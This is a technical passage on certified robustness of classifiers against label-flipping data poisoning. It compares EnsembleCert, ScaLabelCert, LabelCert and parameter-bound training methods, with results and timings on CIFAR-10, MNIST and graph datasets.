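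For two classes, both kernel methods score a test input by adding up the training labels, written as +1 or −1, with a weight for each. In kernel regression, the weights don't depend on the labels, as in the linear defence of Rosenfeld and colleagues. In an SVM they usually do, so one flip can change all the weights. ScaLabelCert avoids this by making the SVM's parameter C, which limits the weight of each training example, small enough to satisfy:

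C × largest row sum of absolute kernel values ≤ 1

Every training example then has the maximum weight whatever the labels are, and a label's influence on the prediction for a test input depends only on the kernel value between the labelled example and that input.

The worst attack is now easy to find, because it always starts with the largest contributions. The defender only has to sort them and count the flips needed to change the prediction. Suppose five labels contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and −2, giving a score of 12, and a positive score means cat. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the first lowers the score by 10 to 2. Flipping the second lowers it by another 8 to −6, and the prediction changes. The classifier can therefore withstand one flip.

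The same approach gives the exact radius of a single model with more than two classes. For 50,000 training images and ten classes, sorting takes roughly 8 million steps per test image. EnsembleCert needs the number of flips that would turn a classifier to one particular class, which is much harder to calculate exactly, so ScaLabelCert calculates a lower and an upper bound instead. The lower bound is enough for a valid guarantee, and the upper bound shows how much larger the true radius could be. In the experiments, the two bounds gave almost the same results for the ensemble.

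### Results with ten groups and a thousand

The largest gains came from kernel regression with strong regularisation, which stops the model from fitting individual labels too closely. The medians in this table include only test images that the ensemble classifies correctly.

| Dataset | k | Labels per group | Highest possible black-box radius | Median certified label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
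| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 5 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 5,000 | 6 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 600 | 82 |

On CIFAR-10, ten groups certify 27% more flips than 1,000 groups. They also certify far more than five flips, the most a black-box certificate could allow with ten groups. An attacker never has to turn more than six of the ten classifiers. For the median image, turning any six to the same rival class must take at least 220 flips, an average of about 37 per classifier.

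The result depends on the regularisation. With very weak regularisation on CIFAR-10, the median rises almost in proportion to the number of groups, as it does for a black-box ensemble. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest that a few flips can then change a classifier's prediction even when its group is large, so the black-box assumption is nearly true. The trend reverses somewhere between regularisation strengths of 1 and 5, and the table uses a strength of 100. With the small-C SVM, the CIFAR-10 median hardly changes with the number of groups until the groups are so small that the black-box and white-box certificates agree.

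Arithmetic suggests why splitting the data can weaken a robust classifier. Suppose it takes 400 label flips to change the prediction of a model trained on all the labels, and 40 to change that of a model trained on a tenth of them. Even if all ten smaller models agree, the attacker has to change only five or six of their predictions, which takes 200 or 240 flips. But if the classifiers are so fragile that one flip changes a model's prediction however many labels it learned from, ten groups are better than one and 1,000 are better still.

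In the experiments, single models had higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same type of classifier. On CIFAR-10, a single SVM still certified some test images against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, while SS-DPA with 1,000 groups cannot certify any image against more than 500. On the task of distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, a single kernel regression model still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the number of flips where the best ensemble, with ten groups, fell to zero. A single model was also better when the base classifier was a linear model with randomly flipped labels.

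These comparisons use the same type of classifier on both sides. Levine and Feizi's original ensembles used less robust classifiers with the same pretrained features. They certified a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups and 485 on MNIST with 1,200 groups. Both figures are higher than EnsembleCert's best in the table, even though Levine and Feizi count all test images, including those the ensemble gets wrong. But a black-box ensemble would need at least 438 groups to certify the 219 flips that EnsembleCert certifies with ten.

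### The time needed for certification

Training takes almost no time with these kernel methods. Kernel regression has a direct solution, and the small-C SVM needs no fitting because all its weights are equal. Most of the computation goes into the certificates, which the defender must calculate separately for each test input.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report these average times on CPUs. They don't include the time a GPU takes to calculate the kernel values.

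| Dataset | Shortest time per test image | Longest time per test image | Time for 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 seconds (50 groups) | just under 2 minutes (500 groups) | 14 hours to 14 days |
| MNIST | 8 seconds | about 4 minutes | 22 hours to 28 days |

The last column assumes that the average time stays the same for the whole test set. By comparison, Levine and Feizi trained 1,000 heads for CIFAR-10 in 5.5 GPU hours. EnsembleCert reduces the one-time training time but adds computation for every certified input. The defender can still return a prediction immediately and calculate its certificate later, or calculate certificates only for important inputs.

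With many groups, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' program spends most of the certification time on the knapsack problem, which it solves separately for each image. With few groups, each group contains more labels, and calculating the upper bounds takes longer because the work grows with the square of the group size. A defender who only wants the guarantee can leave out the upper bounds. The program also processes the groups and classes one after another, although it could do so in parallel.

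The computation needed for prediction also differs, because a kernel method normally compares the test input with every training example, however many groups there are. On CIFAR-10, comparing a test image's 512 features with those of the 50,000 training images takes about 26 million multiplications, about 5% of the work that the shared feature extractor does for each image.

### Limits of the method

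The published results for EnsembleCert, like those for SS-DPA, cover only label flips. The knapsack calculation could also be used against attackers who slightly alter training images, if the defender knew how many altered images each classifier could withstand. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say there is still no efficient way to calculate that number.

The numbers from ScaLabelCert are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network of finite width w, the possible difference in output shrinks in proportion to ln(w)/√w. Increasing the width from 1,000 to a million reduces it by a factor of about 16. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that the theory leaves some constants unspecified, so a defender can't calculate the possible error for a particular network. The defender can avoid this problem by making predictions with the kernel method itself instead of a network.

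The neural networks in the experiments were also very simple. The one for CIFAR-10 had a single hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it could only compute a linear function of features from a separately trained ResNet-18. The result with ten groups therefore doesn't show that ten would be enough for deep networks that learn their own features.

Strong regularisation can reduce accuracy, and the median doesn't reflect this because it leaves out misclassified images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the small-C SVM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained competitive with that of SVMs with larger C.

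Kernel regression also needs a matrix with one row and one column for each training example. For all of CIFAR-10, this matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Splitting the data into ten groups replaces it with ten matrices of 25 million entries, which together need a tenth of the memory. Solving the equations then takes about a hundredth of the work, because the work grows with the cube of the matrix size. Because the full matrix is so large, Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested kernel regression without splitting only on the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s. The small-C SVM doesn't need the matrix, so they could test a single SVM on the full datasets. A linear network like the one for CIFAR-10 could probably avoid the large matrix too, because linear regression can use a matrix with one row per feature instead of one per image.

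### LabelCert: exact certificates for a few labels

LabelCert doesn't require a small C, so it must account for how a flipped label changes the weights of an SVM. It expresses the attack and the training as one mixed-integer linear program. Each training label adds three yes-or-no variables: whether the attacker flips it, whether its weight is zero, and whether its weight has reached the limit C. Twenty labels need 60 variables, and the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 would need 150,000. The time to solve such a program can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

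Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on graph neural networks and report these times on CPUs:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Certify one paper, two classes | seconds to minutes |
| Certify one CiteSeer paper, six classes and 120 labels | 1 to 30 minutes |
| Certify one Cora-ML paper, seven classes and 70 labels, with a simplified method | about 20 minutes on average, up to 6 hours |
| Certify 50 Cora-ML papers together, two classes and 20 labels | 4.2 hours on average, up to 3 days |

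The exact method took too long for all seven classes of Cora-ML. The simplified method lets the attacker choose different flips for each class, which makes the problem easier but can reduce the guarantee. On CiteSeer, its certified accuracy was the same as the exact method's or almost the same. Certifying all 2,740 unlabelled papers in Cora-ML at 20 minutes each would take about 38 days.

Exact certificates also show how fragile a model is. On CiteSeer, a standard graph neural network was 66% accurate, but its certified accuracy fell to 10.7% for one flipped label out of 120 and to zero for two. Because the certificate is exact, these figures mean that, for each test paper the network classified correctly, an attacker could change the infinitely wide network's answer with at most two flips. With a looser certificate, they might only mean that the proof was too weak.

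The guarantees are stronger if the attacker has to use the same flips against all the test papers. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, LabelCert could not certify any prediction individually against four flips out of 20. The collective certificate still guaranteed that 43.6% of the predictions would stay the same, although this figure includes predictions that were already wrong.

An exact certificate gives a model's true radius, but another model with a looser certificate may have higher certified accuracy. Gosch and colleagues' voting ensemble did on this dataset with 10% of the labels flipped.

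### Parameter bounds for finite networks

Neither LabelCert nor ScaLabelCert gives an exact guarantee for a network of ordinary width. Sosnin and colleagues' mixed-integer program gives an exact guarantee for one fixed random seed and order of the training data, but only for small linear models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* handles larger networks by calculating a range for each parameter instead of its exact value.

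Suppose a training step uses 100 examples, one of which may be poisoned, and the average gradient for one parameter is 0.2. If the training program limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, replacing one example can change the average by at most 0.02. The average without poisoning is then between 0.18 and 0.22. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter could fall anywhere in a range 0.004 wide. The next gradient depends on this uncertain parameter, so the range can grow even if the next batch is clean. After training, the defender checks whether the predicted class has the highest score for every combination of parameter values within their ranges.

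With the simplest version of this calculation, each training step should take at most four times as long as usual. A tighter version takes more work, especially for wide networks. The experiments used the better result from the two versions for each parameter. These are the measured times on a server with two L40 GPUs:

| Task | Ordinary training, per step | With parameter bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
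| Household electricity use | 0.12 s | 0.25 s | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.10 s | 0.96 s | 9.6 |
| Steering a car | 42 s | 53 s | 1.3 |

The MNIST model trained for only three steps, each on all 60,000 images, so the run took about five seconds. One run covers all test inputs but only one amount of poisoning, so the defender has to repeat it for each amount. The method can also certify against inserted or altered examples, but if the attacker can insert anything, training has to limit the gradients.

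EnsembleCert's guarantees are much weaker than those of a large ensemble. On MNIST, SS-DPA with 3,000 heads took eight GPU hours to train and certified at least as many images as EnsembleCert at every number of label flips.

The ranges are too wide partly because the calculation selects the most harmful poisoned examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. It also allows the full amount of poison in every batch, even though the certificate covers that amount only once across the whole dataset. Sosnin and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic guarantee against attackers who can't control the order of the data. It assumes the poison is spread randomly across the batches, so it holds only with high probability.

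The ranges grow with each step, and deeper networks widen them further. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. The method works better for regression and two-class tasks than for tasks with many classes, where the bounds on the usual loss function are especially loose.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared parameter bounds with ScaLabelCert on CIFAR-10, using a linear layer trained for two epochs on the same pretrained features. ScaLabelCert had higher certified accuracy at every gradient limit they tried, although the two models were not identical.

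They also used parameter bounds inside EnsembleCert, which lets it certify ensembles of finite networks. For each base classifier, they raised the number of flips by one at a time until the bounds could no longer guarantee its answer. The bounds don't show which class the classifier would switch to, so they used the same number for every class. These guarantees were substantially larger than the black-box ones for the same ensemble. But repeating the calculation for every number of flips took so much computation that they tested only small numbers of groups on CIFAR-10, with linear base classifiers.
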